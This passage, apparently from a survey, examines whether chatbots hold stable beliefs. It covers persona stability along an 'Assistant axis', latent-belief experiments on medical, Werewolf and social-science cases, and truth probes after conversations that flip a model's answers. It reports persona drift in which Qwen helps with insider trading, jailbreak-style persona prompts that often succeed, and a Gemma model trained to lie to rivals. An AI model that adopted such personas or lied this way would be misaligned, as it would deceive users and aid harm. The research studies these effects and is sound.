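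Keeling and Street also reject the user as the holder of the belief. In the film *Cast Away*, a stranded man named Chuck befriends a volleyball he calls Wilson. If Chuck's brother joined him on the island, they would have no reason to agree on what Wilson would say next, because the ball never says anything. But two users who predict whether a chatbot will refuse a request can find out who was right. Keeling and Street conclude that the character is the best candidate for the mind, and that it exists in the conversation, not inside the network. They take no position on whether it is conscious.

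Their test does not support attributing beliefs to every character. They concede that if a user types "You are a pirate" and gets a few pirate clichés, the instruction explains the output without any need to attribute beliefs to a pirate. The Dungeons and Dragons example also suggests that if a model playing a villain still answers accurately outside the story, the Assistant is in the same position as Roberta, and the villain's beliefs are part of its act.

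### Candidates for the holder of a belief

If the character holds the belief, it matters how long the character lasts. The main candidates for what holds a chatbot's beliefs are:

- the weights, which all conversations with the same model share
- the hardware that is running the model at a given time
- the instance, meaning the weights together with one context, whatever hardware runs them
- the thread, which lasts as long as the memory of one conversation, even if another model takes over
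- the persona, either within one conversation or wherever the same model produces it.

Congdon thinks asking where to find the chatbot leads to a dead end. But the answer determines which outputs an observer should compare to judge whether a belief is stable.

Chalmers favours the thread. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he thinks the thing we talk to should process the inputs and outputs itself, persist through the conversation, form a single system, and have coherent beliefs and desires that match the ones it appears to have. The weights fit this description poorly because they define an abstract function that does not change during a conversation and behaves very differently from one conversation to another. The hardware also fits poorly because a service may handle one message in New York and the next in Texas, while a single chip works on many people's conversations at once.

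An instance avoids both problems, but it ends if the service switches from a standard model to a reasoning model mid-conversation. The user would then have talked to two instances in succession, perhaps without noticing. The thread continues through the switch because the second model takes over the first one's context.

In lectures, Chalmers draws parallels with the television series *Severance*, in which office workers have an operation that separates their memories of work from their memories of home. One brain then supports two streams of memory, and a worker at the office may not know things she knows at home. Two conversations with the same model could differ in the same way. The objective interpretationist who commented on the blog pauldfr also assigns beliefs to agents that correspond roughly to conversations. He suspects talk of personas comes from a misguided search for one set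 of beliefs that fits the whole model.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that nothing with a mind lasts through a conversation, because only the transcript connects one step to the next. He compares this to a patient who sees a different doctor at each visit, when the doctors share only the patient's notes. Keeling and Street reply that the comparison would be fair only if each new doctor had the same memories and dispositions as the last, as two copies of one model do.

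Beckmann and Butlin answer Birch with details of how the network works. As the network processes each token, it stores numbers that it uses again at later tokens. When Llama 3 70B predicts what follows the hundredth token, it draws on 64,000 connections to this earlier processing (8 groups of stored numbers per layer × 80 layers × 100 tokens), each carrying 128 numbers. These numbers can represent plans that are not yet in the transcript. Asked for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude produced "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A feature representing "rabbit" was active before Claude began the line.

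A different model cannot use these stored numbers. If it took over after "His hunger", it would have to process the transcript from the start and might finish the sentence with "grew into a lifelong habit". Beckmann and Butlin therefore think a change of model brings a new mind, so they prefer the instance to the thread. When the same model moves to another server, it usually recomputes the numbers from the transcript and gets almost the same ones.

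Their example is about an intention, and it is less persuasive for beliefs. If a model has already told the user that sound can't cross a vacuum, the next model will read that in the transcript and will probably agree. Attributing the belief to the instance or to the thread would then lead to the same verdict on whether it lasted. The verdicts are more likely to differ for a plan that the first model had not yet stated.

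Beckmann and Butlin also take two views based on personas seriously. On the first, a mind is the part of an instance during which a single persona is active, so one conversation may contain several minds in succession. On the second, a persona is the same mind in every conversation where a given model produces it. Chalmers considered the first view and said such entities would be "less persistent than model instances but more psychologically unified".

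The main difficulty for that option is memory. Phineas Gage, a railway worker, became rude and impulsive after an iron rod passed through his head, but most people think he was still Gage, partly because he remembered his earlier life. A new persona in a conversation likewise has access to everything the previous one said, so if it were a new mind, it would begin with another mind's memories.

### How firmly the Assistant persona holds

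A persona that lasted only a few messages would be a poor candidate for the holder of a lasting belief. *The Assistant Axis* most directly measures how well the default persona lasts. The researchers instructed three models with 27 to 70 billion weights (Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3) to play 275 roles, such as a librarian, a ghost and a hermit. They wrote five versions of the instruction for each role and asked 240 questions under each version, which gave 1,200 responses per role. They then averaged the model's activations over the responses that fitted the role, so that each role became a point in the space of possible activations.

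Only 4 to 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70 per cent of the variation among the points. The most important direction ran from fantastical characters at one end to roles like evaluator and consultant at the other, and the roles fell in much the same order along it in all three models (correlations above 0.92). The researchers defined the Assistant axis as the average activation in the model's default state minus the average over the roles, and it points roughly along this direction.

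The researchers then had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. All three models stayed near the Assistant end when they helped with code or writing. They drifted well away from it when the user was in emotional distress or wanted to discuss whether AI is self-aware, even though no user was trying to break the model's character.

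The content of the user's latest message predicted between 53 and 77 per cent of the variation in where the model's next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The researchers infer that the model's position depends more on what the user has just said than on where the model was before. In one conversation, Qwen began as an information broker who helped with insider trading, and a series of ordinary requests for explanations brought it back to the Assistant's usual range. It then refused a request about a fake passport in half of the runs.

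Beckmann and Butlin interpret such results as partial evidence that the Assistant is a region of activations which the model tends to enter and resists leaving. The influence of the latest message suggests that this resistance is weak, although a user's messages also depend on the conversation so far. Their small experiment gives more support to the idea that a persona carries over from one reply to the next. They took a conversation in which Qwen had come to describe itself as conscious, and shifted the stored numbers for its earlier replies by about 15 per cent towards the Assistant. They then asked Qwen ten times who it was, with and without the edit. It called itself a ghost in the machine every time without the edit, and a language model every time with it. They describe the result as preliminary, and they tested only one model.

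Researchers can also hold a model in place. The method in *The Assistant Axis*, called activation capping, changes the activations h whenever their position along the axis v falls below a chosen minimum τ:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along the axis. If the minimum is 5 and the position is 3, the bracket equals −2, so the method adds 2v and moves the position back to 5. If the position is above 5, nothing changes. Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60 per cent on prompts that assign the model a dangerous persona, with no loss on tests of ability. Without capping, those prompts succeeded 65 to 89 per cent of the time.

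The default persona of these models is therefore fairly stable in routine work but easy to change in other contexts. None of the three was among the most capable models of its time, and the researchers ran them without step-by-step reasoning, so newer chatbots may keep their personas more consistently. The measurements also concern character and harmful answers more than factual belief, and a model that has started to talk like a mystic may still deny that sound travels through a vacuum.

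### What narrowing the holder achieves

Suppose a researcher has two conversations with the same model and asks 20 differently worded questions about sound in each. In the first, the model always answers that sound can't cross a vacuum. In the second, the researcher begins by insisting that sound needs no medium. The model agrees, and then answers all 20 times that sound can cross a vacuum.

If the weights hold the belief, the researcher has 40 answers from one holder, split evenly. The chance that two of them, picked at random, agree is:

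(190 + 190) / 780 ≈ 49 per cent

The outputs form 780 possible pairs, with 190 inside each of the two conversations. If each conversation thread holds its own belief, both beliefs are perfectly stable, because the outputs within each thread always agree. If the model holds one belief across both threads, the same outputs agree in only 380 of the 780 pairs, which makes the belief about as unstable as a coin toss.

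Attributing answers to different holders could remove inconsistency trivially. If each answer had its own holder, no holder could be inconsistent across answers, but the attributions would not help predict anything. Goldstein and Lederman, whose work on interpretationism Beckmann and Butlin discuss, therefore want holders whose beliefs are coherent and fairly simple, without dividing the system into too many holders.

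Threads can pass a fair test of this. The researcher could use the first five answers in each conversation to predict the other 15, and in this example she would get all 30 predictions right. The threads also have separate memories, so she can draw the boundary between them before reading any answers. Personas are riskier, because if she declares a new persona whenever an answer changes, no persona can ever change its mind. She needs some independent sign of a change of persona, such as a move along the Assistant axis.

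Treating each thread as the believer doesn't explain opposite day, because the answer changes within one conversation whose memory continues. A single Assistant that plays along explains the change as well as two personas with consistent beliefs would, and it also predicts that the model will answer correctly once the game ends.

Threads also cannot explain why a thousand new conversations all begin with the same answer. None of them contains anything about sound yet, so the explanation must lie in what they share, which is mainly the weights. The weights at least dispose the model to deny, at the start of each conversation, that sound crosses a vacuum, and to keep denying it unless something in the context changes its answer. The view that one persona is the same mind across conversations can accommodate this, since the Assistant would then hold the belief in all of them.

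How much evidence a researcher has also depends on whether the belief is attributed to a single thread or to the model. Twenty consistent answers from one thread are good evidence of what the next answer in that thread will be. They may be little better than one answer for predicting how the model will respond to a different user, because all 20 depend on the same opening messages.

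## Whether a single belief predicts many different responses

Twenty questions about sound in a vacuum all test the same fact in different words, but a person's belief usually affects much more than their answers to such questions. A doctor who thinks a patient probably has kidney disease will say so, order a blood test, and turn down a bet that his kidneys are healthy. If the interpretationist method of attributing beliefs works for language models, one belief should predict a model's responses to equally varied requests.

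In September 2026, Smolin and Wilder tested whether a single belief predicts many different responses. They gave models many different requests about a single case, inferred one number from some of the responses, and used it to predict the others. They call this number a latent belief because nobody observes it directly, and they interpret it as the probability the model assigns to a claim.

### Sixteen requests about one patient

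The test covered three subjects. In the first, the model reads a short profile of a patient from an American health survey and judges whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf, and judges whether a particular player is one. In the third, it reads the materials of a social science experiment and judges whether one group of participants scored higher on average than another.

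There were 500 cases in each subject and 16 requests about each case. For a kidney patient, the model had to:

- state the probability of disease as a number
- choose one of five phrases, from "very unlikely" to "very likely"
- choose one of five ranges of probability
- decide whether to screen the patient, with no further guidance
- decide this again under four rules, which called for screening if the probability was at least 5, 10, 20 or 33.3 per cent
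- decide it four more times, on the assumption that missing a sick patient costs 2, 4, 9 or 19 times as much as screening a healthy one
- accept or decline four bets that win 2, 4, 9 or 19 points if the patient is ill and lose one point otherwise.

The rules, penalties and bets set matching thresholds. For example, a bet that wins 4 points and loses 1 breaks even when 4p = 1 − p, which gives p = 0.2, so someone who wants points should accept it whenever the probability is above 20 per cent. The same threshold applies to screening under the 20 per cent rule, and to screening when a missed case is four times as bad as a needless test. If a model treats the three differently, the wording must be affecting it.

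Each case has one latent belief, z, between 0 and 1. In the main test, Smolin and Wilder inferred z from the three answers about probability and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They set aside a fifth of the cases to test these predictions and used other cases to estimate how each response generally depends on z.

### Why the response curves have to rise

Thirteen yes-or-no decisions have 2¹³ = 8,192 possible patterns. If nothing restricted how z leads to decisions, someone could number the patterns and set z to the number of the model's pattern divided by 8,192. That z would determine all 13 decisions, even for a model that decided at random each time. It would encode the model's behaviour without measuring how likely the model thought the disease was.

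Predicting responses that played no part in estimating z removes the coin-tosser, since 12 tosses carry no information about the thirteenth. It doesn't remove every odd case. A model might reliably recommend screening when z is 0.1 or 0.9 but not when it is 0.5. An observer could predict this, but nobody who wanted to find sick patients would behave that way. Smolin and Wilder therefore require the probability of a "yes" to rise with z. For decisions with a stated threshold τ, they use this formula in their hardest tests:

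logit Pr(a = 1) = α + β[logit z − logit τ]

Here a = 1 means the model answers yes, and logit p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is zero at p = 0.5 and grows as p rises. A positive α makes the model more likely to answer yes overall, and β measures how sharply its decisions respond to the gap between its belief and the threshold.

Suppose that α = 0 and z = 0.4, so that logit z is −0.405. At a threshold of one third, logit τ is −0.693 and the bracket equals 0.288. If β = 3, the right-hand side is 0.86, which corresponds to a probability of 0.70. The other combinations work out in the same way:

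| | τ = 1/3 | τ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| β = 3 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

The belief is above both thresholds, so a model that followed the rule perfectly would answer yes each time. The model with β = 3 nearly always answers yes when the gap is wide. The model with β = 0.5 answers yes only a little more than half the time in either column, so knowing its z would hardly help predict its decisions.

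### How well one number predicted the rest

Smolin and Wilder tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. Their main measure, concordance, is the share of pairs of cases with different responses that the prediction ranks correctly. Guessing scores 0.5. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and z accounted for roughly 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in their responses. Weaker models scored much lower, and scores broadly rose with general ability. Some of the unexplained variation must come from sampling, which can change a borderline decision.

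Smolin and Wilder tried adding a second latent number, which might have helped if, say, a model's bets followed one estimate of the disease and its medical decisions followed another. They also tried more flexible curves. Neither change noticeably improved the predictions for any of the nine models in any subject.

They also tested whether the formula above could predict responses to kinds of request it had not been fitted to. They fitted it to two of the three framings (rules, costs and bets) and tested it on the third, did the same with the three subjects, or did both at once. For the most capable models, the predictions still ranked responses almost perfectly and accounted for about 60 to 80 per cent of the variation. They were much less accurate for the weaker models. This is the strongest part of the evidence, because a curve fitted to kidney patients and Werewolf players can predict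 responses about social science experiments only if the model treats likelihood in much the same way in all three subjects. Predicting a model's bets on kidney patients from its past bets on them would not require this, since a statistician with enough data could do it without knowing what the bets were about.

Smolin and Wilder kept only the cases in which all 16 responses were in a readable format. That was nearly all cases for most models, but only 63 per cent of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B, so its Werewolf score leaves out many of the cases it handled worst.

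The results fit more than one account of what happens inside a model. Every prompt repeated the full case and told the model to reason before answering. It may have worked out a rough probability from scratch 16 times and got about the same result each time. The model learned about the patient only from the prompt, so these beliefs could not have been stored in its weights beforehand, as a belief about sound might be. At most, the weights store a settled way of judging such patients. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

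### How much one stated probability captures

Putting 16 requests to a model each time one wants to know what it believes is impractical, so Smolin and Wilder compared predictions made from the stated probability alone with predictions made from all the other responses. For example, if the full set gives a concordance of 0.90 and the stated probability alone gives 0.87, the stated probability accounts for (0.87 − 0.5)/(0.90 − 0.5), or about 92 per cent, of the improvement over guessing. This share was above 90 per cent for the best models and considerably smaller for weak ones.

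A model's stated probability can be informative even if the model doesn't act on that exact number. To check whether it does, Smolin and Wilder estimated the value of z at which each model was equally likely to say yes or no, and compared it with the threshold in the prompt. GPT-5.6 Terra's values were close to the thresholds. Weaker models' values were further off, and these models often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to take the equivalent action under a rule.

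A model might call an event 60 per cent likely and then refuse a bet on it at 2 to 1. If it accepts such bets whenever its stated probability is above 70 per cent, its refusal is predictable, and an observer can keep the belief and add that the model is cautious about betting. The same caution has to explain hundreds of cases, so it isn't a new desire invented for each surprise. If the model's refusals are unrelated to its stated probabilities, the belief explains nothing about its bets.

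### The branching experiment

The same method can show whether a belief belongs to the weights or to an instance, which includes everything the model has written so far. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about each case without having to give a number. They sampled five separate pieces of reasoning per case, then asked for a probability five times after each piece. The 30 cases in each subject produced 750 answers per model.

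Typically, about half the variance in the answers to one case was explained by which piece of reasoning came before them. For example, if the average answers after different pieces of reasoning have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and repeated answers after the same piece also have a standard deviation of 10 points, the share explained by the reasoning is 10²/(10² + 10²), or one half. This share doesn't measure how large the differences are. If all 25 answers lay between 10 and 14 per cent, the reasoning could still explain half the variance, but the differences would be too small to matter much.

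A larger version of the experiment shows more clearly how much the reasoning matters. The researchers sampled 20 pieces of reasoning per case and made all 16 requests after each one. They then predicted responses using evidence from either the same piece of reasoning or a different piece about the same case. Evidence from a different piece usually helped somewhat, so instances with the same weights tend to reach similar beliefs. Evidence from the same piece generally helped more, and sometimes much more.

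The model that writes "Jamie avoided taking a stance, which is suspicious" has new text in its context but no new information about Jamie. People can also talk themselves into a view, but the effect still makes a model's belief less settled than its answers in any one conversation suggest. *From Drift to Coherence* finds something similar with multiple-choice questions. When a model answers the same question repeatedly in a single sequence, the probabilities of its answers drift at first.

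### When models bet against their own forecasts

Other researchers have found far less agreement between what models say and what they do. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, all now old, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It measured each model's confidence in an answer and then gave the model a chance to act on that confidence.

In the first experiment, the models bet on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about events after their training data ended. As a warm-up, they bet on a fair coin when the market put the chance of heads at 25 or 75 per cent. Six of the seven models always backed the right side, so most understood the task. On the real questions, each model backed the side its own confidence favoured in at most 79 per cent of its bets, and the GPT models backed the other side more often than not. The models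 mostly still backed the same sides when Pal and colleagues changed how much the models should value large winnings, so the bets were not random.

Part of this mismatch may be reasonable. Pal and colleagues measured confidence before showing the model the market's probability, which is evidence about the event. A model that thinks an event 70 per cent likely might see a market probability of 20 per cent, lower its own estimate to 15 per cent, and bet against the event. Pal and colleagues told the models to bet in line with their beliefs, but seeing the market's probability could still change those beliefs. Smolin and Wilder's bets avoid this problem because an experimenter's invented payoffs carry no information about a patient's kidneys.

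The second experiment has no such complication. The models answered trivia questions, and in a separate conversation they could use a reliable search tool if they were unsure. A model that acted on its confidence would search more often when its confidence was low. Most models had moderate positive scores on a scale where +1 means the model always does this and 0 means no relation, and a few combinations of model and method scored near zero. In the third experiment, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. Most models were somewhat more likely to abandon that answer when their confidence was low, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini followed this pattern most closely.

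More accurate models tended to act more consistently with their confidence (an average correlation of 0.51). Calibration correlated only weakly with this consistency (0.17). A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70 per cent of the things it calls 70 per cent likely are true. Pal and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between confidence and action, and think both probably apply. The methods for measuring confidence may miss the belief that guides action, or the models may have no fixed confidence to measure.

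### When decisions reveal more than the stated belief

Wilder also worked on an earlier study, *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which had more mixed results. The researchers gave four medical tasks, each with 200 patients, to GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. They asked five times for both a probability and a decision, in separate contexts. The model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

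They proved that anyone who acts at all sensibly on a belief must meet two conditions, whatever their aims, so they did not have to assume what the models wanted. The first condition is that the belief includes everything the agent knows about the outcome that affects its decision. Suppose that a model gives each of 100 patients a 20 per cent chance of heart disease, then diagnoses 50 of them and clears the other 50. If 20 of the 100 are ill, the probability is perfectly calibrated. But if 15 of the ill patients are among those it diagnosed and only 5 among those it cleared, the decisions reflect information that the stated probability left out.

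All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, but by very different amounts. Yamin and colleagues measured how much a statistical forecast of the patients' true conditions improved when it used the model's decision as well as its stated probability. Averaged over the four tasks, the forecast's error fell by 15 per cent for Llama 4 Scout and by 5 or 6 per cent for each of the other models. In five of the 16 combinations, the decision improved the forecast by less than 1 per cent or made it slightly worse.

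The second condition is that decisions move in the right direction as the stated probability rises, a requirement that Smolin and Wilder later built into their curves. Nine of the 16 combinations clearly met it. Six showed neither a reversal nor a clear increase, and one, Llama 4 Scout on children with fever, violated it. Yamin and colleagues conclude that for the strongest models, a stated probability is an imperfect but useful summary of the belief behind a decision. They add that passing both tests would not prove that the model holds the belief, because a skilful enough liar could also pass them.

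A model may also report its beliefs accurately and still act badly because it ignores the penalty for mistakes. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses four, the model should answer only when it is more than 80 per cent confident. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) finds that models' stated confidence is informative, but that they keep answering under heavy penalties when they should abstain. This suggests that the fault lies more in the aims the models act on than in their beliefs.

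### Probabilities that do not fit together

Other studies set decisions aside and check whether a model's probabilities are consistent with one another. Yamin and colleagues included one such test. If half of a group of patients exercise, and a model gives a 10 per cent chance of diabetes to those who do and 20 per cent to those who don't, it should give 15 per cent to a patient in the group when it doesn't know whether they exercise. The models' errors were typically much larger than those of a statistical model fitted to the true frequencies. Models that did well on the tests of decisions did not necessarily do well on this one.

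*LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) examines how models revise probabilities given new evidence. Bayes's theorem gives the correct revision. If a patient has a 10 per cent chance of a disease, the odds are 1 to 9. A test result that is three times as common in people with the disease raises the odds to 3 to 9, a probability of 25 per cent. The researchers compared several ways for models to take in evidence and measured how far the resulting updates were from the correct ones. Some ways gave nearly correct updates, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb.

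The rule of thumb often led to better results on practical tasks than exact calculation did. Chen and colleagues infer that the models' probability estimates are wrong, so that calculating correctly from them produces a worse answer. A doctor may be in the same position if she recognises a disease well but poorly estimates how often each symptom occurs. Her estimates are inconsistent with her diagnosis, but the diagnosis still predicts what she will prescribe.

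Some of the inconsistency is noise. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) repeatedly asked earlier models the same questions and found that, as with people, the answers varied most for events with probabilities near the middle of the range. Smolin and Wilder build the same pattern into their model of stated probabilities, treating each one as a random draw with mean z and variance z(1 − z)/(φ + 1), where a larger φ means more precise reports. With φ = 24, the standard deviation is 10 points at z = 0.5 and about 4 points at z = 0.05. At that precision, answers of 45 and 58 per cent to the same question are unsurprising as noisy reports of a belief near 50 per cent, though they would contradict each other if each were an exact report.

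### How far the two sets of results conflict

Differences between the models explain some of the conflict. Smolin and Wilder found the best agreement in models much newer than any that Pal and colleagues tested, and the weaker models they tested also responded erratically. But capability doesn't explain all of it, since Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes did worse than much smaller models in Pal and colleagues' experiments. *BayesBench* (Samanta and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models with 3 to 70 billion weights and found that larger ones were better at inferring hidden facts from accumulating evidence, but their predictions did not reliably improve.

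The tasks also differ in how much evidence they give the model. A kidney patient's profile supplies the same facts every time, and much of the task is weighing that short list, so the text strongly constrains the answer. A question about next year's news supplies far less evidence. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* describes a still harder case, a guessing game in which a model has to choose a target secretly and answer yes-or-no questions about it. Nothing in the text of the game fixes the target, and the target implied by the model's answers shifted from turn to turn.

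Results also depend on whether a model gives its answers in one conversation or in separate ones. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that the probabilities models give in separate conversations often break the basic rules of probability, but that stronger models are mostly coherent within one dialogue. In a dialogue, the model can make each new figure fit its earlier ones, so coherence there is weaker evidence that it already held a belief. The same caution applies to *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which reports that models' choices of what to test next agree well with their stated beliefs, because a second language model inferred those beliefs from the reasoning that led up to the choices. Smolin and Wilder's main result does not have this weakness, because the probabilities and the decisions came from separate prompts.

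The choice of measure probably accounts for most of the remaining disagreement. Yamin and colleagues test whether a stated probability contains all the information in a decision, and a large enough sample will reveal even a tiny shortfall. Concordance measures only whether cases are ranked in the right order. A model could score perfectly even if it said 20 per cent when it acted as if the figure were 40, and 30 per cent when it acted as if it were 60. When Smolin and Wilder repeated the test for leftover information using the belief inferred from all 16 responses, they found a shortfall of less than 5 per cent, on their measure, for the most capable models.

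Both sides could therefore be right about a strong current model judging a case it has been given. One number would predict most of what the model says and does about the case, although its probabilities would not all be consistent with each other. The evidence is weaker for small models and for questions about the future. A belief can also predict behaviour without being accurate. Kumaran (2026) argues in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that a model's stated confidence reflects how committed it is to an answer more than how likely the answer is to be right. If so, the stated confidence could predict the model's behaviour very well while being a poor guide to the state of the patient's kidneys.

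### The question the prompts leave out

Smolin and Wilder's 16 requests vary what the model has to do with its estimate, but none is designed to change the estimate. Every prompt describes the same patient and has no conversation before it, and no user insists that the patient is healthy or says that it is opposite day. The branching experiment comes closest because it includes earlier text, but the model wrote that text itself in reply to a neutral question.

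A model could therefore do well on this test and still have beliefs that are easy to overturn. Suppose a long conversation moved z for one patient from 0.1 to 0.8. If the stated probability, the screening decisions and the bets all moved with it, the model would be as coherent as before, and its concordance could be just as high. To find out how easily a belief changes, researchers have to keep the question the same and vary what comes before it.

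## When a conversation reverses what a model appears to believe

The opposite-day experiment kept the questions the same and changed the text before them. After this preliminary experiment, Lampinen and colleagues ran a larger study to test whether long conversations also reverse a model's answers and its internal representation of truth. They mainly used the largest Gemma 3 model, which has 27 billion weights.

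### The questions and the margin score

The researchers had a language model write yes-or-no questions and then rewrite each one so that the opposite answer was true. They removed ambiguous questions by hand and kept equal numbers of yes and no answers in each set, so a model that always answered yes would score 50 per cent. Generic questions covered basic science and the model's own identity ("Are you a large language model?"). Other sets each covered the topic of one conversation, such as whether the model experiences qualia, the felt qualities of conscious experience.

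To see how Gemma represented each answer, the researchers supplied the answer themselves, once as "Yes" and once as "No", and recorded the activations while the model processed that word. A logistic-regression probe then gave each answer a score φ, which is higher for answers it classes as more likely to be true. The researchers summarised each set of questions with a margin score:

margin = Σ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)]

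Here aᵢ⁺ is the true answer to question qᵢ and aᵢ⁻ is the false one. Suppose that "No" scores 2 and "Yes" scores −3 on the question about sound in a vacuum. That question adds 2 − (−3) = 5 to the margin. If a conversation changes the scores to −1 and 1.5, the question adds −2.5. Changing both scores by the same amount leaves the margin unchanged. The margin can be negative even if only some questions have reversed. For example, contributions of 2, 2 and −5 add up to −1.

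### Why the probe's training included opposite day

The first probe, trained only on questions with no earlier text, cleanly separated true answers from false ones on new questions. Announcing opposite day narrowed the gap between their scores considerably, and after the two worked examples the false answers scored higher than the true ones. The scores from a similar probe for ethical answers also reversed.

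Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the first probe detected the answer the chatbot was expected to give rather than the true answer. Later training teaches a chatbot to answer truthfully, so in ordinary conversation the two answers are the same, and the probe could have learned to detect either. On opposite day they differ, because the true answer about sound is still no but the expected answer is yes. The researchers therefore added opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the probe's training data and labelled them with the real facts. A probe that detected only the expected answer would get all of these wrong. Negated sentences similarly help distinguish truth from other properties that match it on plain statements.

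*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how large this effect can be in a simpler game. A model is given a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally but give a rival the opposite. Jayabahu trained a Gemma 2 model with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. He then fitted probes to read the bit from the model's activations and tested them on conversations with rivals, using a measure on which 1 is a perfect ranking, 0.5 is guessing and 0 is a perfect ranking in reverse. A probe fitted only on conversations with allies scored 0.006. One fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so they still contained information about the bit. However, the second probe had about twice as many training examples, and the prompt stated the bit outright, which makes it easier to recover than most facts.

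### Two long conversations

Lampinen and colleagues then tested the improved probe after two conversations. The first, taken from earlier research, was about whether a chatbot is conscious. The second was a role play in which the chatbot describes the spiritual power of chakras (energy centres in the body, according to some Indian traditions) and ends by calling itself a god. The researchers put both scripts into Gemma's context as though Gemma had written the chatbot's side.

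In both cases, the margin for generic questions stayed roughly where it was, while the margin for questions on the conversation's own topic became negative. The probe now gave higher scores to answers it had previously marked as false. Gemma's own answers changed too, as these percentages of correct answers show:

| Questions | No earlier text | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakra conversation |
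|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | |
| Chakras | 77.8 | | | 0 |

Opposite day reversed nearly everything, whereas the two conversations left general facts almost unchanged. The model's identity was less stable once it had called itself a god. The probe still worked on general facts, so the long scripts had not simply broken it. This check is a little weak because the researchers chose which layer to probe partly by how well the probe still worked on generic questions after these same conversations. However, the pattern was similar in nearly all the layers where the probe worked at all.

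Gemma's score of zero on the chakra questions is the most striking result, because a model that was only confused would have got about half of these yes-or-no questions right by luck. Gemma gave the opposite of the correct answer every time. The fall to 36.4 per cent on consciousness is less clear. The three percentages in that row are consistent with 19, 10 and 8 right answers out of 22. Random guessing on 22 questions would produce 8 or fewer right answers about one time in seven, so the answers alone do not rule out guessing. The negative margin is better evidence that the model's view of the topic had reversed.

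The word "correct" also means something different in that row. The researchers stipulated that it was factual for the model to deny having qualia, but nobody has established whether language models have experiences. The row therefore measures how far Gemma moved from its usual answers, which the researchers treated as true. They included the chakra conversation partly because the answers to its questions are less disputed.

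### Changing the conversation

Gemma might have responded differently to replies it had generated itself. To test this, the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma, repeating the original user's messages and changing them only where needed to fit the new replies. The margin reversed in much the same way as in the replay.

In another script, two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. The probe's readings swung from message to message, depending on which side the model was arguing. The researchers also added one exchange to the end of the chakra conversation. In it, the user tells the model that it has been undergoing evaluation and asks it to review its replies, and the model criticises them. This single exchange moved the margin for chakra questions most of the way back, though it stayed below zero. Unexpectedly, the margin for general facts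 also fell, although Gemma still answered 94.8 per cent of those questions correctly.

Stories labelled as fiction changed the probe's readings much less than the conversation about consciousness did. The readings hardly changed when a user asked for a story and received one about a civilisation living inside the sun. They changed somewhat more when the story was about a language model that becomes conscious and has the same name as the model under test. A large amount of text on a topic is therefore not enough to reverse the readings.

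Among the smaller versions of Gemma 3, the 12-billion-weight model showed similar but weaker reversals, and the 4-billion-weight model showed little reliable change, perhaps because it makes less use of its context. The researchers repeated the opposite-day test on Qwen3 14B, from another company, and its readings also reversed. They could not test Qwen3 on the consciousness questions because it got only 52.2 per cent of them right with no conversation, which left no clear starting point to reverse.

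They then tried to change the model's answers by steering, which means pushing its activations in a chosen direction. With no earlier text, the push made the model more likely to say yes. After the chakra conversation, the same push made it more likely to say no to questions about chakras, but after the consciousness conversation, the push still made yes more likely. Steering that works in short conversations may therefore not work the same way in long ones.

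Lampinen and colleagues list several limits on these results. They tested few conversations and few concepts, because each conversation needed its own questions. Posing a question might itself shift what the model represents. The probe reads activations after the answer is in place, so the experiment cannot show that those activations cause the answer. The steering experiment does not show this either, because it changed activations before the answer. Nobody has yet worked out how the network produces the reversal.

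Other researchers had already seen milder effects of this kind. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) tested four models on sentences that followed supporting, contradicting or irrelevant text. The models took relevant text into account, but irrelevant text also noticeably shifted the sentences' representations along the probes' truth directions.

### Characters that change the words but not the probe

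*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) found much smaller changes when models played characters from the past. The researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B to be one of 15 people or types of person, such as Charles Darwin. They then tested it on false statements the character would have accepted and false statements on the same subjects that the character would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that a substance called the luminiferous aether carries light waves. If the model took on Darwin's outlook, the truth probe's scores should move towards "true" for the statements he would have accepted and stay the same for the others.

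Instructions alone made the model give its name, era and occupation in character every time, yet they barely changed the probe's scores. Up to 32 question-and-answer pairs about the character's life also had little effect on the scores. Both methods did have some effect, since scores fell less for statements the character would have believed than for the others.

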